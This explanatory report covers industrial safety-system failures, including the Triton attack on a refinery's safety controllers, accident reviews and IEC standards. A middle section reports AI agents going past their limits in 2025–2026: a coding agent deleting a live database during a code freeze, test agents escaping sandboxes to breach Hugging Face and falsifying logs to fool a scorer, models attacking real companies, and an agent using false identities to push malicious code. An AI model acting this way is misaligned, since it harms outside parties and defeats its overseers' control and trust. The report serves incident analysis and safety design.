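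Later evidence suggests that shutting down the plant was not the intruders' goal. They had already caused a shutdown in June, then worked unnoticed for two months and returned with a new version of the malware. According to the Department of Justice, they designed it to make the plant's systems operate unsafely while appearing normal, which would be pointless if they only wanted to stop production. In an analysis quoted by Security Affairs, FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. OFSI, the British Treasury's sanctions office, likewise says in its *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2022) that there is evidence that the shutdown was inadvertent and that the institute was attempting "a highly dangerous physical consequence".

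It is less clear whether anyone had decided to cause an explosion. Disabling a safety system does no damage unless the process goes wrong. In the first section's worked example, the control system failed dangerously 0.1 times a year and the interlock missed 1 failure in 100. If an intruder secretly disabled that interlock for two months and did nothing else, the chance of an accident in that time would rise from about 0.017% to about 1.7% (0.1 × 2/12). To make an accident likely, the intruder would also have to disturb the process. The intruders at Petro Rabigh had also breached the control system, so they may have been able to do this.

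They might equally have wanted to save that ability for a future conflict, an interpretation E&E News bases on US intelligence assessments. Some in the industry have speculated that they were practising on a Saudi plant before attacking others. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, has called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people", according to SecurityWeek. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that its makers were building a tool that could kill people and accepted that risk.

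### A human intention

Boeing's designers deliberately bypassed the column cutout, and Uber's engineers deliberately switched off City Safety, but both wanted their own systems to work and believed that people would provide the missing protection. In the attack on Petro Rabigh, the intruders set out to defeat the plant's protection. Triton, like the Therac-25's software, had no intentions of its own and followed the instructions people had written.

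The usual safety figures are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attack because they cover only chance failures. An attacker looks for the weakest point, learns from each failure and tries again. Some weeks after the August shutdown, for example, the intruders broke into a file server to find out how the refinery had responded.

The remedies therefore aim to put protections out of a network intruder's reach. The FBI recommends an isolated network for safety systems, regular checks on who holds the keys, and an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protections that contain no software, such as relief valves, barriers to hold spilled chemicals, and shutdown circuits built from relays. A relief valve will open at its set pressure whatever an intruder has written into the controllers. The hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 similarly blocked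 the effects of a programming error without detecting the error itself.

### Later attempts

The group remained active after 2017. Between February and July 2018, according to the Department of Justice, the conspirators studied similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into their owner's computers. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for the European Union's institutions, relayed a FireEye report of an intrusion at a second facility. The group had spent almost a year in that facility's networks before reaching a workstation used to program the safety system. In March 2022 the FBI warned that the group was still targeting the energy sector and that vulnerable older controllers remained in use.

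None of these accounts reports that the group altered the safety controllers at a second plant. The most recent dates from 2022, so they cannot show whether another such attack took place between then and late 2026.

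## AI agents that went past their restrictions in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that the developer OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Within weeks, another developer, Anthropic, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in their own tests had also acted against outside organisations. Unlike the Triton malware, which people aimed at a plant's safety controllers, these agents were working on test tasks, and nobody had directed them at the targets they attacked. Proposed causes include the tests, the agents' permissions, their training and the models themselves.

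### Instructions, permissions and sandboxes

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic told the US standards agency NIST, but agents built on language models typically work in a loop:

1. A person or a program gives the model a task and some instructions.
2. The model writes out some reasoning, followed by a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page.
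3. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result.
4. The model reads the result and chooses its next step. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

The Therac-25's software and MCAS followed rules that programmers had written in advance. An AI agent chooses its own sequence of actions, so its designers have to limit it without knowing what it will try.

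Developers restrict AI agents mainly with instructions, permissions and sandboxes. An instruction tells the model what to avoid, but it is not an interlock, because it does not block the action if the model ignores it. Permissions determine which accounts, files and networks the agent can use. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Developers may also add classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous behaviour, and monitors that alert staff to it.

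In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an application. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. The public account comes from Lemkin's posts and from Replit's chief executive, who called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones.

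### Hugging Face: isolated agents that found each other

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well models can attack software. Each task hides a piece of data called a flag, which the agent must retrieve using a specified vulnerability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Two reports from 26 August 2026 describe what happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the longer timeline. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is by two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

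| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices this and some of the messages |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage in an internal service for installing software |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and resumed its tests; agents set up a new message board |
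| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity; the next day staff connect it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took over another organisation's test environment, hosted by the cloud company Modal, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

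All the sandboxes could use the same service for installing software. Weaknesses in that service let the agents communicate with each other and reach the internet. This was a common-cause failure, because one shared component broke two kinds of isolation.

Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

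OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. But among the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In one transcript that OpenAI quotes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical".

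### What the agents were trying to achieve

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that most of the effort had a different purpose, which they explain as follows:

1. Many agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the specified vulnerability, although they had not intended this.
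2. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.
3. From the benchmark's published paper, they inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and would reject this method.
4. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer. They searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might reveal how it worked.

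The inference in the third step was wrong. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers days before the attack and passed. OpenAI confirms that nothing the agents did afterwards improved their scores.

OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Both accounts describe cheating, but they call for different remedies, because better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

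Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The evidence of deception doesn't contradict him, but it is less reassuring. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% falsified some entries, apparently as small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were always trying to mislead the automated scorer, not a person.

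The independent report has several limits, which its authors acknowledge. OpenAI set the period they could examine and agreed on seven questions with them. Six of these closely matched questions METR had already published, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the authors say that, apart from the redactions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. They spent six days at OpenAI with some 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the reading. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had shut it down.

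### The warning in May

The OpenAI team that noticed the messages and internet access in late May did not convey their significance to the people who handled the July outage. Those people blocked one route the agents had used, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

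Petro Rabigh's engineers had done much the same after the refinery's first shutdown in 2017. In both cases, staff saw a technical failure that they knew how to repair. OpenAI's staff had more evidence available because the agents wrote down what they were doing, but nobody was reading it. OpenAI used programs to monitor the written reasoning of agents in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It says that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

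### Three organisations breached through an open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. On 30 July 2026 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which reports that Claude had breached three real organisations in six runs, the earliest in April.

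In the tests, Claude had to break into fictional systems to find a flag. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

| Model | What it breached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name; the model obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real and continued |
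| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A security company, after the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded it was a simulation |
| An internal research model (one run) | One company's online application, after a scan of about 9,000 possible targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In the second case, a false instruction distorted the model's later reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then found reasons to believe the prompt, including the 2026 date on the systems, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. When automated scanners at real companies installed the package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

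Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this rate does not measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can. The total covers runs in which the model could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not report how many of those runs gave it both a live connection and a reason to look beyond the fictional target.

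Anthropic, the models' developer, produced its account with help from a partner that shared responsibility for the mistake. In July, Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, adds that Anthropic paused training and tightened its security.

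### A British test with the safeguards off

AISI, a government body, tests what attackers could do with the most capable models. In July 2026 it ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total on the live internet that went beyond the test.

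In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful. AISI had not seen a model target real people in this way before.

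AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. The institute found no harm outside the test, though it said only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases. The agents did not try to break out of their sandbox, since they already had open internet access.

The developers are unlikely to have staged the incidents to advertise their models, although the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected this. Hugging Face reported an intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and a government laboratory with no product to sell found similar behaviour in models from both developers.

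### Misconfigured tests

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. This explanation fits Anthropic's own cases best, because the prompt was false and closing the open connection would have prevented all three breaches.

That explanation fits the other cases less well. At OpenAI the sandbox was supposed to be closed, and the agents had to find previously unknown weaknesses to get out. Bad test design still contributed. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI also found that a faulty prompt in some of its runs had led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But AISI's agents also went past their restrictions in some runs where they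 had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### Broad permissions and missing safeguards

Both incidents depended on the access the agents had been given. Lemkin's agent could write to a live database, and AISI's agents could contact anyone on the internet. AISI concedes that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people, because it had not thought such instructions necessary.

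The strongest evidence for this explanation is an experiment run after the incident. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT, and found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded in its technical report that its production guardrails would have recognised the incident as unsafe. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

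All these claims come from the companies that sell the models, and the independent investigators did not examine how well the safeguards worked. A hundredfold reduction would also matter less in a test with tens of thousands of agents. If 700 agents had attacked without the safeguards, about 7 would still have attacked with them, and one agent's discovery could help all the others.

### Training that rewards finishing the task

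Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including cheating. OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to find hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of tools became more common as the run went on. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI believes this grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked in teams.

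This is direct evidence that the habits existed before July and that training had failed to remove them. It is weaker evidence that training caused the attack, and OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". Nobody outside the company has checked, because the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has called for further investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the planned remedies would address it.

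One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that the cause might simply be that a system trying very hard to complete a task will find communication, concealment and influence over the evaluator useful, without having been trained to value any of them. Nobody had told AISI's agent to deceive people, and the institute similarly regards the deception as a by-product of persistence with a hard task.

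### Differences between models

If the environment explained everything, different models in the same environment should behave alike. AISI's figures allow a rough comparison.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If both were equally prone to doing so, a gap at least this large in GPT-5.6 Sol's favour would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they were not, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one agent.

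Anthropic's three models also responded differently to evidence that their targets were real, and only the newest stopped. Anthropic notes that the models faced different tasks and that three incidents are not an experiment. Still, the four runs by Opus 4.7 are hard to explain by misconfiguration alone, because the model recognised that it was attacking a real company. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour by going to such lengths to publish its package, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

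OpenAI judged the breach to be as much a failure of its models' alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

The agents could reach outside systems mainly because of their environments, while their training and dispositions help explain why they tried. A closed connection at Anthropic, a working monitor at OpenAI or narrower internet access at AISI would probably have prevented most of the harm, whatever the models' tendencies were. Containment is therefore the more dependable remedy for now, but it has to hold against agents that look for its weak points. Random failure rates are a poor guide to whether it will, as they were with the human attackers at Petro Rabigh.

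### New safeguards after the incidents

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models in August 2026. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on a smaller scale and gathered more evidence of alignment. Some other research was slowly resuming, and the rest was waiting for further upgrades. OpenAI now requires a monitor to read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or tests. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fast-moving agents can do a good deal in that time, and OpenAI eventually aims to make the shutdown automatic. It is also changing its training to reward models that stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

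AISI is restricting internet access in its simulated networks, adding live monitoring, and checking that the intended solution to each task works. Its stated principle is that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits.

### AI and industrial control

These agents went past instructions, permissions and network barriers, and the damage was to data and computer systems. None of them disabled a physical interlock, so the incidents give no direct evidence of how an agent would treat a guard switch or a relief valve. They are still relevant to whether anyone should connect an agent to an industrial plant.

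*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* addressed this on 3 December 2025, before the incidents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes in places such as dams, water works and chemical plants.

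The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such places. CISA's reason is that the models are unreliable, because they can produce plausible but false information. Developers also usually build some randomness into them, so the same input does not always lead to the same output. The agencies add that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that technical standards for AI were written mostly for office computing.

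The guidance does not oppose AI in industry. Simpler predictive models already help to detect faults in equipment and plan maintenance, and language models typically work in the business network, on data exported from the plant. For owners who want to go further, the main recommendations are these:

- Send data out of the plant's network to the AI system, and give the AI system no standing connection back in.
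- Limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision.
- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Test the system away from the live plant first, and log its actions under an identity of its own.
- Add the new ways in which the AI can fail to the plant's safety procedures.

The first recommendation, one-way transfer, would have the widest effect. The Petro Rabigh intruders reached the safety controllers from the business network, and an agent that strayed from its task on that network could try the same route. One-way transfer blocks the route for both, even if nobody predicts what either will do.

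Human approval is a weaker protection. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may miss what it misses and lose the skills to run the plant by hand, and that an active system can cause problems faster than operators notice them. False alarms, which were also the difficulty with Uber's emergency braking, add to the operators' burden. The guidance advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

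Developers are connecting agents to physical equipment. Anthropic has opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification that lets agents operate laboratory and factory devices such as microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. According to Strands Agents, a software project that is adding support for the standard, devices declare their limits, interlocks and emergency stops, and agents work within them by default.

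Such a declaration tells the agent where the limits are, which the prompts in several of the 2026 tests did not do. The protection it provides depends on how those limits are enforced. A separate circuit in the device that blocks dangerous commands, as in the Therac-20, works regardless of the agent's reasoning. A limit that exists only in software the agent can change is no more independent than the Therac-25's safety checks were.

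## What studies of many accidents say about causes and remedies

An investigation of one accident can show what went wrong, but not how common its causes are elsewhere. Three government reviews, from Britain, France and the United States, looked for common causes in dozens or hundreds of failures. All three trace many of the failures to the design of the systems.

### Three reviews of past failures

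HSE's *Out of control* (2003) examines 34 incidents involving control systems and identifies the phase of the system's life in which each primary cause arose. It is the second edition of a review first published in 1995, with updated references but the same analysis. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a summary for building managers, gives the share of incidents for each phase. The incident counts in the table are calculated from those shares.

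| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Commissioning means testing and setting up a new system before normal use. About two-thirds of the primary causes existed before normal operation began.

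Specification problems were the most common cause by a wide margin, but HSE studied only 34 incidents. Even if it had chosen them at random, the true share caused by specification problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. That whole range is well below the share implied by Leveson's view that nearly all accidents involving software come from specification errors. However, HSE counted failures of whole control systems, while Leveson was writing about software.

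In a larger review in June 2014, the French Ministry of Ecology analysed 325 industrial accidents recorded up to the end of 2012 in ARIA, its accident database. It chose accidents that involved the "processing function", the part of an automated system between the sensors and the valves, which includes the computers, their programs, the screens and the operators who watch them.

In 50 of the 325 accidents, the problem was missing or incomplete automation. In the other 275, the processing function failed. The ministry attributes 102 of these failures to components and 173 to monitoring errors, in which a control room operator missed, misread or mishandled a situation.

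Operators may be less of a weak point than those figures suggest. Half of the monitoring errors were failures to perceive something, and in nearly 80% of those the necessary information was not available. For example, a sensor was out of service, or the designers had never provided a reading. So in about 40% of the monitoring errors (0.5 × 0.8), the operator could not have seen what was happening.

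The ministry also identified 314 root causes, since one accident can have several. Specification and design account for 45% of them, including 20% for programming. Training, work organisation and maintenance account for 46%. Over half of the accidents happened outside normal operation, for instance during maintenance or a restart.

Sheridan and Nadler (2006), of the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre, summarised 38 events for NASA in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, although they give the number as 37 in their abstract. The events extend beyond industry and include the Nagoya crash, a confusing ballot paper in Florida and the video recorder's remote control.

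The review sorts the causes into design, procedure, management and training, and assigns most of the events to more than one category. It concludes that the cause in almost every case was poor design of the way people and machines work together, not a random failure of either. The categories are based on one author's judgement, and the review was meant to draw lessons from varied failures, so it illustrates this conclusion more than it tests it.

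Sheridan and Nadler offer an explanation that fits the French figures. In their account, automation keeps people in the system as supervisors, who must plan, monitor and intervene when the automation fails. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in the 1980s that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

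### Why the shares are not failure rates

Reviews of accidents can count only the accidents that someone recorded and investigated. Suppose 1,000 accidents happen, 200 because of specification errors and 800 because of worn parts. Investigators examine 30% of the specification cases, because they are more puzzling, and 5% of the worn-part cases. They write 60 reports on specification errors and 40 on worn parts. Counting the reports would suggest that specification errors cause 60% of accidents, when the true share is 20%.

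The French ministry warns of this selection bias, but its size is unknown. Some industries report accidents more fully than others, and the authorities watch high-hazard sites more closely. ARIA also records events rather than hours of operation, so it often lacks the technical detail of a reliability database.

Even a clear trend in accidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many hours the systems operated. In France, the average number of these accidents recorded each year tripled from 1992–2001 to 2002–2012. The ministry suggests that the spread of central computer control might explain the rise. If three times as many plants had such systems in the second period, the systems were, on average, as safe as before.

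Accident studies tend to miss the successes of interlocks, because there is usually no accident to report when an interlock stops a machine in time. The 50 French accidents with missing or incomplete automation give some indirect evidence of what automation can prevent, because the ministry believed that better automation would have prevented them or made them less severe. The ministry concludes that automation improves safety overall, but its accident counts alone could not establish that.

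The share of incidents attributed to each cause also depends on how reviewers count. HSE gave each incident a single primary cause, while the French and American reviews allowed several. If an operator makes a mistake because a screen is blank, an investigator who looks no further than the mistake will record a human error instead of a design error.

Even allowing for these objections, faults in specification, later changes and unusual operating phases recur across countries, industries and decades, which is enough reason to design against them. This pattern does not show how often any of them will cause an accident in a particular plant.

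### One tank, two kinds of analysis

Engineers analyse such accidents, before or after they happen, in two main ways. They can trace chains of component failures and assign probabilities to them. They can also use Leveson's method, which treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard, and look for dangerous commands that can occur even when every component works.

A hypothetical tank illustrates the difference. It holds a flammable liquid that must stay warm to flow. A controller fills the tank to 85% through an inlet valve and keeps the liquid at 80°C with an electric heater in the tank. A pump draws liquid out as the plant needs it. The tank also has a high-level trip, in which a separate float switch closes a shut-off valve on the inlet if the level reaches 90%, and the valve stays closed until someone resets it.

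**Following the chain of failures.** The analysts choose an event to prevent, here an overflow, and build a fault tree back to its causes. The level gauge reads too low 0.05 times a year, and the inlet valve sticks open 0.05 times a year, so the control system fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. When the trip has to act, the float switch fails on 0.5% of occasions and the shut-off valve on 1.5%, or about 2% together. The tank overflows

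0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year,

or once in 500 years.

The calculation also shows that the shut-off valve is the place to spend money, because it accounts for three-quarters of the trip's failures. If the engineers add a second, independent valve, both valves fail together on about 0.02% of occasions (0.015²). The trip then fails on about 0.52% of occasions, and the tank overflows about once in 1,900 years.

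**Looking for unsafe control.** Leveson's theory is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and the method for applying it to a design is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts name the hazards and diagram who or what controls each part of the system, and with what feedback. They then ask how each command could be dangerous. STPA gives four possibilities, shown here for the command that switches on the heater.

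| How a command can be unsafe | Heater command in the tank |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | The liquid cools and blocks the outlet |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The heater runs without liquid around it |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | At start-up, the heater comes on before the tank has filled |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The heater stays on while the tank empties |

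Finally, the analysts look for reasons why the controller might give the dangerous command. For the heater running dry, they could find this sequence:

1. The controller fills the tank to 85% with liquid at 20°C and heats it to 80°C. The liquid expands by 0.1% per degree, so the level rises to 85 × 1.06 = 90.1%. The trip closes the inlet.
2. The pump keeps drawing liquid out. The inlet stays closed, so the level falls until it exposes the heater and the temperature sensor.
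3. The sensor now measures the vapour, which is cooler than the liquid was. The controller responds by raising the heater to full power.
4. The bare heater overheats and may ignite the vapour.

The trip has worked exactly as designed, and nothing has broken. In the fault tree for overflow, its action counts as a success. The French ministry found it "quite commonplace" for an automatic safety shutdown to turn a minor incident into a serious accident. The remedy here is an interlock that keeps the heater off unless liquid covers it, and a better shut-off valve would make no difference.

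### Objections to each method

The fault tree's probabilities cover component failures but not specification errors. The Therac-25's analysts left software errors out of their fault tree. An analyst could draw a second tree for a fire in the tank and include the sequence above, but would have to think of that sequence first, and the method gives little help with that.

STPA has the opposite weakness, because it does not estimate how often failures occur. It would show that the shut-off valve might fail, but not that the valve fails three times as often as the float switch. Without those frequencies, analysts may find hundreds of dangerous scenarios and have no way to rank them, and they cannot show that a design meets a numerical target such as a safety integrity level.

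Investigators who apply Leveson's theory after an accident can describe almost any accident as "inadequate control", so the label explains nothing until they name the missing constraint and show that it would have made a difference. The tank example also favors STPA, because whoever invented the example chose the flaw in it. A real team could work through the same table and never think of the liquid expanding.

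A plant needs both methods, because STPA helps engineers decide what the protections have to do and the fault tree helps them decide how reliable the equipment must be. Neither method helps if the team studies only normal operation. The French ministry notes that suitable methods of risk analysis had long existed, but designers tended to ignore restarts, emergency shutdowns and other temporary phases.

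### Remedies in working terms

The reviews and standards suggest five main remedies. The evidence for them comes from studying what failed, not from comparing plants with and without each remedy, so it doesn't show how many accidents each one would prevent.

A protective system needs its own sensor, logic and valve, and it must not depend on anything else that a failure of the control system could disable. HSE counts everything the safety function needs, including utilities such as electricity, as part of the safety system. Engineers can check for independence by tracing each cable and power supply to its source.

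At a French chemical works, such a check would have found that one cabinet held all the automation cables. The cables shared a single tray, although the plant had backed up its power lines. On 24 July 2010, a fire in the cabinet cut off control of the process for two hours. The gas scrubber and the controls of the basin meant to hold accidental spills stopped working. Ammonia solution escaped into the river and killed about 400 kg of fish.

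Diverse designs protect against common-cause failures in the equipment. The tank could have a float switch and a radar gauge from different manufacturers, so that sticky deposits or a programming fault would be unlikely to disable both. This would not protect against an error in their shared specification, because both devices would still close the inlet at 90% and leave the heater on.

**Alarms when protection is lost.** At a cosmetics plant on 2 May 2012, a toxic gas leaked during a delivery, and so much of it reached the detectors that their signal went off the scale. Because of defective electronic cards, the safety system treated this as a broken sensor and took no action. The manufacturer had discovered the defect in 2008, but nobody had replaced the cards at this plant. When a safety system reads a sensor as broken, it has lost a protection and should at least report the loss. The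 French ministry advises plants to display in the control room which components are working, out of order or bypassed.

More alarms can also make matters worse. Guidelines recommend 150 to 300 alarms a day for a control room, but North American surveys cited by the ministry found averages of 1,200 in the oil industry and 2,000 in energy. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. When a protection is lost, it is often better to block the next dangerous step automatically than to add another alarm, although each fault in the protection then stops production.

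**Control of changes.** HSE traced a fifth of the incidents it studied to changes after commissioning. In July 2009 a French chemical plant moved to a new process control system, and nobody transferred the setting for the recommended flow of salt water to a gas scrubber. The flow stayed at its minimum, and 2.5 kg of ammonia escaped. A useful procedure lists every setting and protection that a change could affect, requires someone to approve the change, and has the relevant tests repeated afterwards.

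Temporary bypasses also need testing. At another French plant in February 2002, bypassing the low-level alarm on a nitric acid line also bypassed the high-level alarm, because of a programming error. A flow meter then gave a false reading, too much acid entered the reactor, and the reaction ran out of control and released a cloud of nitrogen oxides. To catch the error, a test of the bypass would have had to check that the high-level alarm still worked.

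**Testing restarts.** Test teams usually have to show that a system works, so they can easily spend their time testing normal operation. The French ministry recommends also testing start-ups, long stoppages, emergency shutdowns, and operation with some components broken or locked out. If a computer stores its protections as data, as on the Cambrian Coast line, the tests should include a restart in which the data fails to load.

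Engineers should also disconnect each sensor and check how the plant responds. In April 2006, staff at a French chemical plant disconnected a faulty pressure sensor for maintenance. The loss of its signal opened a steam valve, and in half an hour the steam heated part of a distillation column from 24 to 120°C. Sulphur dichloride leaked out and produced a cloud of hydrogen chloride. The losses came to €270,000, and a neighbouring unit was idle for 18 days.

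Operators also need practice in these phases, because they supervise when the automation stops. A British survey published in 2002 found that only 3% of 107 automated sites had a training simulator.

### What the standards require about separation

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants. Both standards require engineers to consider whether the control system could cause danger, and to keep it from disabling the protection.

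Under IEC 61511, engineers need not build the ordinary control system to the safety standard if it is separate from the safety instrumented system and independent enough not to compromise it. They may combine control and safety functions in one system, but then every part that could interfere with a safety function must meet the safety requirements. A part that could affect several safety functions must meet the strictest safety integrity level among them. IEC 61508 similarly treats a control system that is not sufficiently independent as safety-related.

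The rule does not require engineers to separate the controller from the safety trip, but it gives them a practical reason to do so. If the tank's controller also ran the high-level trip, changing its ordinary filling program could count as changing a safety system and require the same checks. Using a separate float switch for the trip keeps the safety-related part small.

The tank's trip has to act about once in ten years, which HSE would class as "low demand" because it is less than once a year. By failure rate alone, the trip reaches SIL 1 with one shut-off valve (1 failure in 50 demands) and SIL 2 with two (about 1 in 190). If the specification did not mention the heater, even SIL 4 equipment would leave it on.

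### Rules for AI in safety functions in late 2026

These standards assume that engineers can write down what a safety function must do and check the software against it. A machine-learning model gets much of its behaviour from training data, which makes both steps harder. The international standards bodies have begun to address this but are still preparing detailed requirements.

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) gives guidance on three uses of AI. An AI system can be part of a safety function, such as a camera system that stops a machine when it detects a person. An AI system can also control equipment while a conventional safety function guards against its errors. Finally, engineers can use AI to design or develop safety functions.

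Of these, AI control backed by a conventional safety function is the easiest to reconcile with the requirement for independence. A float switch closes the valve when the tank is 90% full, whether a simple program or a neural network controls the filling. An AI system inside the safety function is harder to justify, because its errors may follow patterns in its training data that component failure records don't describe.

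A fuller document, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to set requirements for the same three uses, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. The project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the specification's third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

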